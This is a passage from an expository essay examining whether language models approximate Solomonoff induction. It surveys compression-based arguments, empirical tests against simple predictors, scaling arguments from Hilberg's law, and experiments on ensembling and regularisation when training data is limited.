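Language models train on human text, not on the output of random programs. Young and Witbrock propose that Transformers are nevertheless bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction, and that they approximate it to some degree without special training. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei make the stronger claim that lowering a language model's loss is itself a way of approximating M.

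The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability 2^(−1000), arithmetic coding can store the text in about 1,000 bits. A program containing the model and those bits can decode and print the text, so it is one of the programs in M's sum. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so its program has more weight. Training thus raises a lower bound on M's probability for the text.

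In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept this construction but object that a rising lower bound need not come close to M, because other programs may contribute much more. For example, a language model that can't calculate π would need over three million bits to encode a million of π's decimal digits, while a short program prints them all. To draw conclusions about M's forecasts from the construction, Wan and Mei have to assume that the lower bound is about equal to M, as the later version of their paper states.

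The main argument against the claim uses the same equation that explains why training works. The equation shows that log loss is lowest when the network reproduces the distribution of its training data, whatever that is, and it includes no preference for short programs. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments that preference came from the random programs, and in a language model it would have to come from the text or the network's design. More computation with the same data and network brings the network closer to the same optimum. Zenil and colleagues deny that low log loss is enough to show that a network has learned something like M, but they don't deny that a network could learn it.

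In another test, 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters predicted streams made up of three different digits. They were compared with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a simple predictor that uses only how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can trail it by at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits on any stream. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst stream. The best model trailed the KT code by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

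But M itself might not pass this test. The only guarantee is that M trails the KT code by no more than the length of a program for that code, which could easily be 40 bits. It matters more whether the gap stops growing, as M's must. Over 256 digits, the gap settled at 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit but kept growing for three others. This is better evidence that some models lack M's guarantee, though 256 digits is a short test. The result may also depend on the set-up, because the researchers ignored any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which for one model was as much as 83 percent.

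In another test, they listed 177,591 simple programs and checked whether a model's forecasts could be any weighted average of these programs' forecasts. The forecasts could not be in 80 of 91 cases, and the measurements were too noisy to tell in the other 11. This test is weaker because any predictor that considers explanations outside the list, including M, would fail it.

The tests also didn't show whether larger models are closer to M. The larger models' losses were more consistent with a preference for short programs in one model family and less consistent in another. Putting a space after each digit changed the results for both families.

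A smaller experiment by Zenil and colleagues suggests that searching among programs helps even without Solomonoff's weights. Predictors saw 16 bits and had to forecast the next 64. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54 percent right. A mixture of candidate programs weighted by length got 65 percent, but a mixture that gave equal weight to every program matching the 16 bits got 75 percent.

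*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* raises a different objection, that the work of Young and Witbrock and of Wan and Mei leaves out the training stage. Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence, whereas a language model learns from a large collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one sequence would add information about their order, which may be meaningless. The paper instead gives a weight to every universal machine and updates these weights after each document. The excess log loss on the whole collection is then at most log₂(1/h) bits, where h is the starting weight of the machine that generated the documents. The updated predictor is again a Solomonoff mixture, so ideal training amounts to choosing a better universal machine.

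### Does text have a short description?

The losses of language models have fallen roughly as a power of the amount of training data, with no sign of levelling off. If the source of human text had a short program, M's total excess loss on it would be small, and more data would soon stop helping. Achille and Soatto conclude that the process behind the data must have effectively unbounded complexity.

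The argument relies on Hilberg's law, a conjecture that the information shared by n tokens of past text and n tokens of future text grows as n^β, with β between 0 and 1. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.) If β were one half, 100 times as much text would contain 10 times as much information about the text to come. Under a more general version of this law, the gain from past data has no fixed upper limit, because longer solutions to new tasks can reuse more of that data.

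Achille and Soatto add that a solver that already has the universal prior would have nothing to learn from data drawn from it. A new network has to acquire the prior from examples, so their point is consistent with the benefits that Grau-Moya and colleagues found.

The steady improvement is weaker evidence about M. No predictor with limited computation can extract all the structure in its data. The encrypted stream, for example, has a 2,128-bit description but looks random to such a predictor however much of it the predictor sees. Human text could therefore have a much shorter description than we would infer from the scaling of language models. That description must still be long, because text records many facts about people and places that don't follow from one another.

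### How far computation has replaced text

Several recent experiments directly measure the trade-off between text and computation by fixing the amount of text and increasing the computation. This matters in practice because, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the amount of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation used to train on it grows fourfold.

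The experiments were limited to 200 million tokens of training text. With the usual method, repeating the text or enlarging the network helped only up to a point, after which the network overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in the training text. A network of 1.4 billion parameters, for example, did worse than one of 600 million. Much stronger regularisation, which keeps the parameters small, solved this problem. The largest networks did best with about 30 times the standard strength, and the loss then fell steadily as the network grew.

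Averaging the forecasts of several separately trained networks helped more. Even three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues extended the curves to infinitely many networks of unlimited size and calculated how much more text the usual method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss per token | Equivalent increase in text, extrapolated | Equivalent increase, networks actually trained |
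|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, best result | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong regularisation | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| The same, with averaging | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The advantage remained more than fivefold at every dataset size tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens. Eight networks then generated new text, and a single small network with 300 million parameters, trained on both this text and the original, kept 83 percent of the gain from averaging.

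Kim and colleagues also trained an existing language model on mathematical text. Eight averaged copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 percent for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. Part of the reduction comes from better training settings, which the single copy did not have.

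In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) cite Solomonoff induction as their reason for averaging many models instead of refining one. They trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. During training, they repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the parameter updates and saved a copy of the network at each low point. Most copies also learned from the previous copy's predictions. The final predictor weights the copies by how well they predict separate text in combination, because nobody can calculate the weights that Solomonoff's theory would give them.

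| Method, with 100 million tokens | Passes through the text | Loss per token | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate networks, averaged equally | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times |

These multiples are larger than Kim and colleagues' partly because the two groups measured against different baselines. Returns from extra passes diminish quickly. In the last two rows, almost four times as many passes raised the multiple only from 12 to 12.9. Returns diminish much sooner in ordinary training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that up to four passes through a text are almost as good as new text, after which the gains fade rapidly.

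Kim and colleagues' curves also suggest that a loss of about 1.9 per token would remain even with unlimited text. At 200 million tokens, the usual method's loss is about 1.85 above that floor. Unlimited computation, used in the best way they found, would shrink this gap by a little under a third, to about 1.27. Some of the remaining gap must come from facts that the 200 million tokens don't contain, like the unseen bits of the random table. The rest may come from structure that is in the text but that these training methods can't find, like the key of the encrypted stream. The experiments can't show how much comes from each.
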